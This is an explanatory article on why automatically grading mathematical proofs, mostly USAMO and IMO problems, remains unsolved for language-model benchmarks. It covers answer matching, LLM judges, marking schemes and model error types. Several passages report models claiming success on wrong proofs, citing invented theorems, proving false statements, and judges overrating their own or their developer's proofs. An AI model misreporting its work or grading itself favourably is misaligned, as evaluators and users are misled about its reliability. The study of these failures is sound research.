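# Why automated grading of mathematical proofs remains an open problem for language-model benchmarks

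## What does it mean to grade a proof, and why do benchmarks need it done automatically?

A mathematical proof is an argument that shows a statement to be true. It starts from accepted facts and the conditions of the problem, and each step follows from what came before. If every step holds, the conclusion covers every case of the statement, even if there are infinitely many. Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary prose mixed with formulas, usually typeset in LaTeX. These are called natural-language proofs, to distinguish them from proofs written in a formal language that a computer can check. Grading a natural-language proof means deciding whether the argument establishes the statement and, if it doesn't, how much of the work it has done.

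Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write many proofs like these, and anyone who wants to know how well they do it has to grade the proofs. The model that writes a proof is called the solver.

Much of the test material comes from olympiads, contests for school students in which the answer to each problem is a written argument. The best known is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which has six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. The problems need no calculus, but the arguments are hard to find. Each problem is graded from 0 to 7. A 7 means a complete proof, a 6 usually means a sound proof with a minor gap, and low marks are given for real progress short of a solution. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) follows the same format. According to *Report on the 54th Annual USA Mathematical Olympiad*, by Bajnok, Berman and Treviño,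 308 students took it in 2025.

Other contests, such as the AIME, a qualifying exam for the USAMO, score only a student's numerical answers. A computer can grade such an exam by final-answer matching, which means comparing each answer with a stored correct one.

Some olympiad problems look similar at first. USAMO 2025 Problem 5 concerns the sum

$$\sum_{j=0}^{n}\binom{n}{j}^{k}.$$

Students must find, with proof, every positive whole number $k$ that makes this sum a multiple of $n+1$ for every positive whole number $n$. The answer is all even $k$. Ruling out odd $k$ takes one line, because for $n=2$ the sum is $2+2^k$, which is not a multiple of 3 when $k$ is odd. The hard part is showing that every even $k$ works. Of the 286 students who submitted a solution, 129 scored 1 point and 74 scored 7. Bajnok and colleagues do not break the marks down, but the answer and the easy half were presumably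 worth about one point together.

A "prove that" problem goes further, because it states its conclusion in advance and leaves no answer to find.

### What a grader receives

USAMO 2025 Problem 1 is one such problem. Given positive integers $k$ and $d$, the task is to prove that there is a positive integer $N$ such that, for every odd integer $n>N$, the digits of $n^k$ in base $2n$ are all greater than $d$.

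For example, if $k=2$ and $n=9$, then $n^k=81$ and the base is 18. Since $81=4\cdot 18+9$, the digits are 4 and 9. When $k=2$, the digits for any odd $n$ are $(n-1)/2$ and $n$, so both exceed $d=3$ once $n$ reaches 9. No list of such cases amounts to a proof, since the claim covers every $k$, every $d$ and every large odd $n$. A computer also can't grade the proof by comparing $N$ with a reference answer, because any sufficiently large $N$ is correct and a solver can state a correct one alongside a broken argument.

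A grader may also receive a reference solution, a known correct proof to compare with the submitted one. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, use one that takes $N=2^{k-1}(d+1)$. It numbers the digits from the right, starting at $i=0$, and writes each as

$$a_i=\left\lfloor \frac{n^k}{(2n)^i}\right\rfloor \bmod 2n=\left\lfloor \frac{n^{k-i}\bmod 2^{i+1}n}{2^i}\right\rfloor,$$

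where the half-brackets mean rounding down and "mod" means the remainder after division. The numerator on the right is a multiple of $n$, because $n$ divides both $n^{k-i}$ and $2^{i+1}n$. It cannot be zero, because $n$ is odd. So it is at least $n$, the digit is at least $n/2^i$ rounded down, and that exceeds $d$ once $n>2^{k-1}(d+1)$. One thing remains. Since $n^k<(2n)^k$, the number has at most $k$ digits, so the positions $i=0,\dots,k-1$ are all there are.

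The other document is the marking scheme, a list for this one problem of what earns and what loses points. The USAMO publishes no official scheme. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, wrote their own after checking solutions from community forums, and divided the 7 points for Problem 1 like this:

| Step in the proof | Points |
|---|---|
| A closed formula for each digit | 1 |
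| Swapping the rounding and the remainder, to get an expression that is easy to bound | 3 |
| Bounding that expression from below | 2 |
| Choosing a large enough $N$, with a proof that $n^k$ has at most $k$ digits | 1 |

Ospanov and colleagues include a sample proof, scored 6, that copies the reference solution almost word for word but omits the line stating that $n^k<(2n)^k$. Everything in the proof is true, and the missing line is short, but without it the proof covers only the last $k$ digits and doesn't show that there are no others.

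Some schemes are more elaborate. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a scheme for Problem 2 of the same contest, with points for four checkpoints, caps on the total (no more than 5 if a key lemma is flawed) and a list of things that earn no points, such as working through specific examples. A language model drafted the paper's schemes from reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of the drafts reasonable and of high quality.

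Both documents describe a route to the result, but a correct proof may take another. Chen (2025), in *USAMO 2025 Solution Notes*, solves Problem 1 by looking at the last $\ell$ digits of $n^k$ together. They form the remainder of $n^k$ on division by $(2n)^\ell$, and the Chinese remainder theorem, a standard result about combining remainders, shows that this remainder is $n^\ell$ times a positive whole number. The bound on the $\ell$-th digit follows directly. Chen never swaps a rounding with a remainder, the step worth 3 of the 7 points in the table, so a grader has to recognize that the proof achieves the same thing in a different way. Chen also states without proof that $n^k$ has $k$ digits, and a grader who reads the last row very literally might withhold the point. Petrov and colleagues left such decisions to their judges, telling them to award points where appropriate when a solution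 did not fit the scheme.

Reference-based grading uses a reference solution, a marking scheme, or both. Reference-free grading, which uses only the problem and the submitted proof, is harder because the grader must in effect work out what a correct solution requires before judging whether the proof meets those requirements.

### Why benchmarks want a machine to do it

A language-model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for scoring the answers. Evaluators run different models on the same tasks and compare their total scores. When the answers are proofs, grading them by hand quickly becomes a lot of work. Petrov and colleagues gave eleven models four attempts at each of the six USAMO problems, producing 264 proofs. Two human judges graded every proof, which made 528 gradings, and each further model would add 48.

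Human grading also makes it hard to treat every model alike over time. Five of the eleven models were added after the first round of grading, when the judges no longer saw the proofs in fully anonymous form. Benchmark scores are mainly useful for comparison, and a gap between two scores may come from the marking if models are graded differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends using the same scoring criteria and the same graders for every model. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, argues that a proof judge has to stay fixed because the model under study changes from one experiment to the next, and that the judge's price recurs throughout the study. Such a judge is needed even more in systems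 that write, criticise and revise a proof in a loop, because every round requires a judgement.

Machine grading is cheap enough for benchmarks. In Grayzel's tests, grading one proof cost from 0.16 cents with a small open model to about 16 cents with a leading commercial one, so a single pass over 264 proofs would cost between 42 cents and 43 dollars. But the results vary somewhat between runs. When Grayzel reran the cheap models on the same 200 proofs, their rate of agreement with human graders typically shifted by about two percentage points.

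Automation suits evaluators who are short of time, expertise or money, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* points out, but it cannot serve every purpose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating can push evaluators towards whatever a machine scores easily, at the expense of what they set out to measure. In mathematics, for example, the most prominent benchmarks long used problems whose answers were numbers or expressions, largely because a computer can mark those.

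The three candidates for grading a proof are human experts, LLM judges and proof assistants. Human experts, often former olympiad contestants, are the standard against which researchers measure the other two, but they are slow and expensive. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's proof. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language, so a natural-language proof must first be formalized, or translated into that language.

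### Three tasks inside one grade

Grading a proof can mean deciding whether it is correct and complete, awarding partial credit, or locating the error. A grader can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another.

The sample proof for Problem 1 shows that judging whether a proof is correct and complete, scoring it, and locating its errors are separate tasks. The proof is not strictly correct and complete, because it lacks a bound on the number of digits, but it deserves six points. An LLM judge could arrive at 6 by objecting to the bounding step, which is sound, and its score would be right by accident. A judge that rejected the proof outright for the missing bound would have found the real error but misjudged its weight. Even the yes-or-no verdict depends on the passing threshold. Grayzel counts 6 or more as a pass, so this incomplete proof would pass.

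Measured results also differ by grading task. *RefGrader*, a study of Gemini 2.5 Pro as a grader, found that it reliably flagged incorrect solutions in a single step but struggled to calibrate partial credit. Similarly, on a sample of 200 proofs, Grayzel found that the best cheap judges matched the leading commercial models at pass or fail, but the commercial models were better at ranking proofs by quality. Grayzel's prompt allowed all the judges only the scores 0, 1, 6 and 7, so they could not award the 2 to 5 points that human graders often give.

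The grading task that matters depends on how the result will be used. To count solved problems, a benchmark needs only the verdict on each proof. Partial credit distinguishes a solver that found the main idea from one that found nothing, which is why Ma and colleagues chose the 0–7 scale over a plain "correct" or "incorrect". Anyone who wants to repair a proof needs to know where the error is.

### In what sense the problem is open

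Automated graders exist, and LLM judges are now a standard tool. But nobody has yet built a grader whose verdicts people can rely on without human checking on new problems, in other fields of mathematics and for future solvers. Ma and colleagues write in slides for a 2026 machine-learning conference that "evaluating proofs remains unsolved".

High agreement rates can overstate how well automated judges grade proofs. Given a reference solution, the best judges in Grayzel's sample agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions on 84% to 88% of proofs. A judge that failed every proof unread would have agreed on 71.5%, because humans had failed most of the proofs. On the full set of 1,000, Grayzel also tried passing a proof only if three judges all passed it. Humans had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed under this rule. Passing a proof that experts judge wrong or incomplete is a false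 acceptance, and failing one that experts judge correct is a false rejection. Grayzel concludes that such judges approximate human grades but "cannot certify that a proof is correct".

Finer grades are harder to assign. Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in solutions to the USAMO 2025 problems and compared the scores of two experts with those of LLM judges. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, with large disagreements counting more than small ones. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. No LLM judge matched that, and the best scored 0.53 in reference-free grading. The set is small, with 48 solutions to six problems. Its errors are also deliberately subtle, so a judge might do better on the cruder mistakes that solvers make unprompted.

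Olympiad proofs are also easier to grade, because almost every problem has a reference solution. Research problems usually have none, and Ospanov and colleagues call writing a good marking scheme without one an open problem in itself. The mathematicians behind First Proof, a test built on research-level problems, paid human experts to spend two days at Harvard grading proofs from four AI systems on ten problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* quotes one of the organisers, Lauren Williams, calling the work "kind of a painful, thankless task". The experts accepted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to fix. Some proofs were still borderline under that standard, and the best system's score was reported as six or seven out of ten.

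## Why is checking the final answer not enough?

Final-answer matching avoids the need to read an argument. The evaluator tells the solver to put its short answer in a marked box, where a program can find and check it. The main difficulty is that the same number can be written in different ways, such as 1/2, 0.5 and 3/6.

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on newly held contests, deals with this by checking each answer twice. A program turns the LaTeX in the box into an algebraic expression and tests whether it equals the stored answer, and a language model also compares the two. A person looks at any case where the program and the model disagree. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses only a language model, which finds the answer in the solution and decides whether it means the same as the stored one. It can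 therefore accept "all real numbers except −4" where the stored answer is $(-\infty,-4)\cup(-4,\infty)$. On 800 solutions, it agreed with human graders 791 times (98.9%). It rejected eight correct answers and accepted one wrong answer.

A checker this accurate makes large comparisons cheap. Balunovic and colleagues ran more than 50 models on contests totaling 162 problems, nearly all with short answers, for about $2,000 in model fees. But the 98.9% figure measures only whether the checker recognizes a correct answer, not whether the argument that led to it is valid.

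### What the answer leaves out

Many olympiad problems have no final answer to check. Four of the six problems on the USAMO 2025 ask only for a proof, and a fifth asks which of two players wins a game, so a random guess would be right half the time. Benchmark builders can rewrite such problems to end in a number or an expression, as Luong and colleagues did for some of the 400 short-answer problems in IMO-AnswerBench, but this changes what the benchmark tests. The geometry problems in that set are mostly calculations of angles and lengths, because those have short answers.

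When a problem has a final answer, that answer may be far easier to find than to prove. One example is USAMO 2025 Problem 5, introduced above, which requires the sum $S(n)$ of the $k$-th powers of the binomial coefficients $\binom{n}{i}$ to be a multiple of $n+1$ for every $n$.

For $k=4$ and $n=1,2,3,4,5$, the sums are 2, 18, 164, 1,810 and 21,252, which are divisible by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 respectively. For odd $k$, divisibility already fails at $n=2$. A few minutes of such calculations suggests the answer "all even $k$", which is correct and is all that an answer checker tests.

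A solver might go further and notice that the case where $n+1$ is a prime $p$ is easy. Each binomial coefficient then leaves a remainder of 1 or −1 when divided by $p$, so its even powers leave a remainder of 1. The sum has $p$ of these terms, so it is a multiple of $p$. This argument is sound, but it does not cover $n=3$ or $n=5$, where $n+1$ is not prime.

The general proof takes a prime $p$ and a power $p^e$ that divides $n+1$, and sets $n'=(n+1)/p-1$. The key step is

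$$\binom{n}{i}=\prod_{j=1}^{i}\left(\frac{n+1}{j}-1\right)\equiv\pm\binom{n'}{\lfloor i/p\rfloor}\pmod{p^e},$$

which means that the two sides differ by a multiple of $p^e$. If $p$ does not divide $j$, the factor for that $j$ behaves like −1. The remaining factors, where $j$ is a multiple of $p$, multiply together to give the smaller binomial coefficient. An even power removes the sign. As $i$ runs from 0 to $n$, each value of $\lfloor i/p\rfloor$ occurs exactly $p$ times, so

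$$S(n)\equiv p\,S(n')\pmod{p^e}.$$

Now $n'+1$ is a multiple of $p^{e-1}$. By induction on $e$, so is $S(n')$, and therefore $p^e$ divides $S(n)$. Applying this to every prime factor of $n+1$ finishes the proof.

Final-answer matching would give full marks to three solvers who all box "all even $k$", even if one only tabulated small cases, one proved only the prime case and one wrote out the whole induction. On the 0–7 scale, the table of small cases is worth about one point at most, and the induction is worth nearly all the rest. Matching would also give zero to a solver who carried out the induction correctly but boxed a wrong answer because of an error in the one-line argument against odd $k$.

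### *Proof or Bluff* and the USAMO

By early 2025, several models were scoring as well as top students on the short-answer AIME. Petrov and colleagues tested whether the same models could write proofs. They began within hours of the release of the USAMO 2025 problems, before the solutions could enter any model's training data. They told the models to include every step and warned that stating only the result would not be enough.

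The four judges had all been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. They practised on three problems from the previous year's contest, and then each graded three of the six new problems. They also recorded the first error in each failed proof.

All six models in the first round, published in March 2025, scored below 5%. Of the models added later, a May update of DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 30%. The table shows the USAMO results alongside the AIME 2025 scores that Balunovic and colleagues report for the same models.

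| Model | AIME 2025, answers | USAMO 2025, proofs | USAMO points out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May update) | 89.2% | 30.0% | 12.6 |
| o3 | 89.2% | 21.7% | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 91.7% | 19.0% | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | 4.8% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 53.3% | 4.3% | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.2% | 3.6% | 1.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 65.8% | 2.9% | 1.2 |
| o3-mini | 86.7% | 2.1% | 0.9 |

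The comparison omits Grok 3 and o1-pro because they have no AIME score. It also omits Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 25% on the USAMO, because the two papers may have used different versions of the model.

o3-mini scored above 84.4% on the AIME, the mark for the top 1% of human participants, yet it came last on the USAMO. On Problem 5, no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7. In one attempt, QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but boxed only the number 2. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer.

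The judges sorted the errors into four kinds. Faulty logic was the most common. In Problem 2, for instance, Claude 3.7 proved a claim for one index and then treated it as true for all of them. Other proofs relied on unproved assumptions, such as o3-mini's unstated assumption that a point in the geometry problem lay outside a certain circle. A third kind, which the paper calls "creativity", covers strategies that could never have worked. In Problem 3, for example, most models tried to prove that the wrong player wins the game. The fourth kind, errors in algebra or arithmetic, was less of a problem, except for the original DeepSeek-R1.

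Many of these errors do little harm when only the final answer is graded. Models often checked small cases and then stated that the pattern held in general, and o3-mini often called essential steps "trivial". Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the judges could not find. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, even when their proofs were wrong. The notable exceptions were two attempts by o3 at Problem 2.

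Petrov and colleagues also tried to replace the human judges with o4-mini, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, giving each the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded proof. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 graded very poorly. o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, compared with 0.9 from the human judges, and ranked QwQ first of the eleven models. o4-mini was much closer to the human marks, but it overmarked models from OpenAI, its own developer, by 8.5 points on average, compared with 2.8 for the rest.

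*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper from the MathArena project, reports much higher scores a year later: 95.2% for GPT-5.4 and 98.2% for GPT-5.5 on the USAMO 2026. Language models graded the proofs, and people then reviewed the grading. The models' failure in 2025 was therefore not a lasting limit on what they could prove, but it showed that a model could score 87% on the AIME with almost no ability to write an olympiad proof.

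### How often does a right answer come with a bad proof?

Comparing the AIME with the USAMO is an imperfect test because USAMO problems are harder, quite apart from requiring proofs. Some of the gap would remain even if both contests had short answers. A cleaner test is to have people read the reasoning in attempts that got the right answer to short-answer problems.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) did this as part of a much larger project. It contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 problems, about 84% of which are at high-school level. Thirteen judges with olympiad backgrounds graded the proofs over four weeks, and about a tenth of the proofs went to two judges. To speed up grading, o4-mini supplied summaries that pointed to possible errors but gave no verdict. The judges' agreement with o4-mini's own verdicts did not change significantly after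 the summaries were introduced, which is some evidence that the summaries did not sway them.

Judges marked each proof correct or incorrect, and a correct proof was one that would earn at least 5 points out of 7. They could forgive a small slip in calculation or an edge case that was easy to fix. They had to fail a proof that generalized from a pattern without justification, cited an obscure or invented theorem, or left out a long calculation. If a model skipped a hard step, they had to assume it could not do that step.

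Dekoninck and colleagues compared final-answer accuracy with proof accuracy on 112 problems from four short-answer contests held in 2025, including the AIME. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar answer accuracy, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%. The paper's text gives no comparable figure for o4-mini or the other models.

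The paper also reports that only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. This is probably a share of all its answers, right and wrong, because o3's answer accuracy averaged about 87% on the three of these contests for which Balunovic and colleagues list a score, and the drop from 87% to 59.5% matches the reported "almost 30%". If so, about a third of o3's right answers came with an invalid proof. If the 59.5% refers to right answers alone, the share was about two-fifths. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, less than a tenth of right answers came with an invalid proof.

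Omitted steps counted against a proof, so a model that reasoned well but wrote tersely could fail. The corpus cannot fully distinguish terse writing from faulty reasoning, so o3 was not necessarily guessing a third of the time. This hardly matters for a benchmark of proofs, since a proof must include its hard steps.

On problems at the level of these four contests, a right answer can be good evidence of a sound argument, depending on the model. The best model's right answers came with a valid proof more than 92% of the time on each contest. This evidence is weaker for harder problems, because the share of invalid proofs rose with difficulty. Geometry had the highest share of any subject.

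### Can answer scores still rank the models?

A defender of final-answer matching could accept all this and reply that benchmarks exist mainly to compare models. If the models that are better at finding answers are also better at writing proofs, final-answer scores rank the models correctly even though they overstate every model's ability.

IMO-Bench, the suite that Luong and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, allows a test. Besides the 400 short-answer problems it has 60 proof problems, which human experts graded on the 0–7 scale for the paper's main results. Half of these form a basic set, up to the level of a middling IMO problem, and half an advanced set that goes up to the hardest. These are the systems that scored 60% or more on answers:

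| System | Answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 71.8% | 83.8% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| o4-mini | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |

The drop in scores from short answers to advanced proofs is partly due to the proofs being harder. The basic proof set is a fairer comparison and, if anything, favors the proof scores, because it has no problems of the hardest grade, while 29% of the short-answer problems are in that grade. Grok 4 still scored 26 points lower on the basic proofs than on the short answers, and DeepSeek R1 scored 32 points lower, but Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored 12 points higher. Proof scores therefore can't be estimated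 by applying the same reduction to every model's short-answer score.

Answer scores do separate strong models from weak ones. Across all thirteen systems with both scores, including weak ones such as Claude Opus 4 (22.3% on answers and 2.9% on advanced proofs), the rank correlation between answers and advanced proofs is 0.83, where 1 would mean the two orders were identical and a value around 0 would mean they were unrelated. Among the seven systems between 60% and 75% on answers, however, the correlation is only 0.32, and a buyer or researcher is usually choosing between models about this close. Seven systems is a small sample, and Google DeepMind used these benchmarks to develop Gemini Deep Think, which may have helped its proof scores. But Grok 4 and GPT-5, neither of which is a Google model, rank in the opposite order on both proof sets from their order on answers.

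Results from the IMO 2025 suggest one reason for such reversals. Balunovic and colleagues had each model write 32 proofs per problem and choose the best one. Grok 4, which averaged 90.4% on their four short-answer contests, scored 5 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5% on the same contests and scored 13.3. Many of Grok 4's initial responses were very short, often giving an answer with no explanation, which loses no points when a program checks only the final boxed answer.

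By 2026 the best systems had closed the gap. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3% on MathArena's short-answer problems and 98.2% on the USAMO. On the advanced proof set of IMO-Bench, the best score in 2025 was 65.7%. By March 2026 a system called Aletheia had reached 91.9%, according to the expert-graded leaderboard quoted in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). Short-answer contests were also becoming too easy to rank the leading models. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the AIME and HMMT, a contest run by Harvard and MIT students.

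Below the very top, there was still a gap between answer and proof scores in the May 2026 results from *Beyond Benchmarks*. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.4 on answers, 85.8% to 82.3%, but trailed it on USAMO proofs, 74.4% to 95.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on answers and 47.0% on proofs. The answer and proof rankings of the seven listed models agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But neither the agreement nor the reversals are strong evidence, because the USAMO has only six problems and the 21-point difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 is little more than one problem's worth. The paper warns against using such small contests to compare models.

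Its research-level tests are larger and show a sharper split. One of them, ArXivMath, has 103 short-answer questions drawn from the abstracts of recent papers. In another, BrokenArXiv, the model is asked to prove 87 statements from such abstracts that have been altered to make them false. A model passes if it responds that the statement is false or that it has no proof. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.0% and 66.4% on ArXivMath, but 37.7% and 16.2% on BrokenArXiv. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore gave supposed proofs of about five in six of the false statements.

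## What makes a written proof hard to judge?

If a grader can't judge a proof by its last line, they have to read all of it. For example, they might have to check a proof that $a^2+b^2+c^2\ge a+b+c$ for positive numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ with $abc=1$.

A natural start is the fact that $x^2\ge 2x-1$ for every number $x$, which is $(x-1)^2\ge 0$ rearranged. Applying it to $a$, $b$ and $c$ and adding the results gives

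$$a^2+b^2+c^2\;\ge\;2(a+b+c)-3\;=\;(a+b+c)+(a+b+c-3).$$

So $a+b+c\ge 3$ would finish the proof. Suppose that three solvers get this far and then part ways.

The first proof uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means (AM-GM): the average of three positive numbers is at least the cube root of their product. Here the cube root is 1, so $a+b+c\ge 3$. The proof is complete and receives 7 points.

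The second solver writes only that $2(a+b+c)-3\ge a+b+c$, "so we are done". This is true, but it needs $a+b+c\ge3$, which the solver never mentions. The written argument therefore never uses the condition $abc=1$, and without that condition the inequality being proved is false. For $a=b=c=\tfrac12$, its left side is $\tfrac34$ and its right side is $\tfrac32$. A reader who knows AM-GM may supply the missing line without noticing that it is missing, and LLM judges tend to do the same.

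The third proof starts from the fact that the product of $a$, $b$ and $c$ is 1, infers that each must be at least 1, and concludes that their sum is at least 3. The numbers 4, ½ and ½ show that the inference is wrong, since their product is 1 but two of them are less than 1. Their sum is 5, which is consistent with the conclusion. Because the conclusion is true, a grader who tests only the claim about the sum will never find a counterexample.

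All three proofs end with the same true statement. A lenient grader might give the second a 6, since everything in it is true and the gap is one standard step. The third deserves less, perhaps 4, because it gets the problem's only condition wrong. But a strict grader could give both the same mark, because the second solver may have held the same false belief.

### What goes wrong in model-written proofs

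Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, sorted the flaws in a large set of such proofs. Seven evaluators, all former olympiad medalists or people with doctoral-level training, read solutions by five models to 455 problems from the IMO Shortlist, the pool from which the IMO picks its problems. No model solved more than 3.8% of them. The evaluators gave each failed solution one or more of six labels:

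| Flaw | What the solver does | Where it is more common |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing wrong facts | Relies on a theorem or fact that does not exist or is false | Problems with no final answer; geometry |
| Proposal without verification | Describes a method and never shows that it works | Problems with no final answer; geometry |
| Begging the question | Assumes what it has to prove | Geometry |
| Proof by example | Checks a few cases and declares the general claim | Problems with a final answer; rarer in geometry |
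| Trial and error | Finds solutions by guessing and does not rule out others | Problems with a final answer; algebra |
| Calculation mistakes | Makes an arithmetic or algebraic slip that ruins the argument | No clear pattern reported |

Invented facts were the most frequent flaw in four of the models and the second most frequent in the fifth. Unverified proposals came next.

Those models date from early 2025 or before, and the mix of errors has changed since. *RefGrader* applied the same labels to 90 Shortlist solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and found fewer naive errors such as proof by example. It also added a seventh label, "wrong logical conclusion", for mathematical errors that fitted none of the six. *LeanPRM* (2026), a collection of 10,634 proofs, has a more mathematical list of errors, including invalid bounds, wrong constructions and missing cases. Unjustified assumptions account for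 21.3% of the incorrect proofs in its unfiltered pool, but that figure is rough because the labels start from steps that failed in Lean, and a blind audit of 30 steps labeled as unjustified assumptions found 13 sound.

### How much detail does a proof owe?

Nobody writes out every step of a proof, so a grader has to decide which omissions matter. The judges for Dekoninck and colleagues could deduct a single point for a skipped step that "follows without much reasoning", but they had to fail a proof that called a step trivial when it was not immediately obvious. Many steps fall between these two rules because they are obvious to one reader and not to another, as in the second ending above.

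A proof sometimes omits the step that makes the problem hard. Mahdavi and colleagues discuss a Shortlist problem about a network of 2,019 users, each with either 1,009 or 1,010 friends. An event can happen when a user A has two friends, B and C, who are not friends with each other. B and C become friends, and A loses both. The task is to prove that some sequence of events leaves everyone with at most one friend. The model's solution correctly observes that each event reduces the number of friendships by one, then says to keep going until nobody has more than one friend, because an event will always be available. But three users who are friends only with each other have two friends each, and no event can change that. The hard part of the proof is showing how to avoid such dead ends, and the solution covers it in one sentence under a heading about strategy. Referees of First Proof, the research-level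 test, made a similar remark about solutions that detail the routine parts and skim the hardest ones.

A written proof can omit steps that the solver worked out. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect, based on the visible reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, that many unverified proposals arise when a model fails to identify which calculations to copy into its answer. The grader sees only the answer and must mark it as written.

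### Which theorems can a solver cite?

The same question comes up when a proof cites a theorem instead of proving it. Any proof can cite AM-GM. For less familiar results, Dekoninck and colleagues told their judges to accept any theorem that has a Wikipedia article and that a quick search would find. The solvers' instructions added that citing a result from a paper would earn zero if the result was beyond high school or early university courses. A famous but advanced theorem therefore meets the judges' rule but may earn zero under the solvers' instructions.

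Invented theorems can take a lot of work to reject. In USAMO 2025 Problem 6, cupcakes stand in a circle, and each of $n$ people can divide the circle into $n$ runs of neighboring cupcakes, each run worth at least 1 to that person. The task is to prove that the cupcakes can be shared so that everyone gets a share they value at 1 or more. Petrov and colleagues reproduce an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a "Fair Partition Lemma" and attributed it to a paper with an emoji in its title. The lemma states the problem without the circle, so the groups no longer have to be runs of neighbors. That version is false, and fair-division researchers know counterexamples with only three people. The proof looks short and complete if the grader trusts the citation, and checking the lemma requires searching the literature or working out why the circle matters.

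A citation can also mislead when its source is real. In more than 15 solutions in the Open Proof Corpus, Gemini cited geometry problem G8 from the 2004 IMO Shortlist, often for problems unrelated to geometry and always where it seemed stuck. Because G8 exists, checking that the reference is real would not have exposed the error.

### False steps, circles and missing cases

A false lemma near the start of a proof can invalidate everything after it, however careful the rest is. Another Shortlist problem has $n$ blocks, each weighing at least 1, with a total weight of $2n$. The solver must show that for every $r$ from 0 to $2n-2$, some of the blocks together weigh between $r$ and $r+2$. A model began with the "observation" that any two different subset weights differ by at least 1. Blocks of 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.5 are a counterexample, because the first two differ by only 0.5. Correcting the lemma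 would not rescue the proof, because the argument needs an upper bound on the gaps between successive weights and the lemma would give a lower bound.

An error can also sit in a single symbol. DeepSeek-R1, in an example from Dekoninck and colleagues, argued that when $abc=1$,

$$\frac{a+b}{a+b+1}+\frac{b+c}{b+c+1}+\frac{c+a}{c+a+1}\ge 2.$$

In one attempted proof, the solver correctly showed that the left side of the inequality is at least $3-\tfrac13(\sqrt[3]{a}+\sqrt[3]{b}+\sqrt[3]{c})$ and that the three cube roots add up to at least 3. The solver then combined these to get a lower bound of $3-1=2$. But the cube roots carry a minus sign, so a larger sum makes the bound smaller. At $a=8$, $b=1$, $c=\tfrac18$, the bound is only about 1.83. The inequality is true, and every step except the last is correct. But changing only the last step can't fix the proof, because the earlier estimate is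 too weak to give 2 and the solver needs a sharper one.

Circular arguments are hard to spot for a different reason, since they may contain a lot of correct work. In one problem, a polynomial $P(x,y,z)$ does not change when $xy-z$ replaces $z$, when $yz-x$ replaces $x$, or when $zx-y$ replaces $y$. The task is to prove that $P$ is a polynomial in the single expression $x^2+y^2+z^2-xyz$. A model expanded the brackets for all three substitutions, confirmed that they don't change this expression either, and concluded that $P$ "depends only on" it. The expansions prove that every polynomial in the expression has the symmetry, but the solution assumes the converse, which is the statement it had to prove.

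How serious a missing case is has little to do with how long it takes to fill in. Asked for all functions $f$ on the integers with $f(2a)+2f(b)=f(f(a+b))$, a model tried functions of the form $f(n)=kn+c$ and found the right ones: $f(n)=0$ and $f(n)=2n+c$. It dismissed all other functions as "difficult to satisfy". Two substitutions would have ruled them out. Setting $(a,b)$ to $(0,m+1)$ and then to $(1,m)$ gives the same right-hand side, so

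$$2f(m+1)-2f(m)=f(2)-f(0).$$

The function therefore rises by the same amount at every step, so it must have the form $kn+c$. Filling the gap takes two lines, but those lines contain the problem's main idea. A grader who treated the omission as minor would give far too many points.

Finally, a proof may be sound but prove a different statement from the one asked. USAMO 2025 Problem 2 concerns all polynomials of a certain kind, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking worked out only the case with roots $1,2,\dots,n$ and claimed the general result. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026), which studies proofs about route-finding algorithms, lists solving a narrower problem and dropping a given constraint as separate errors. A quick test for dropped constraints is to look for where the proof uses each condition, and the second ending of the $abc=1$ problem fails it.

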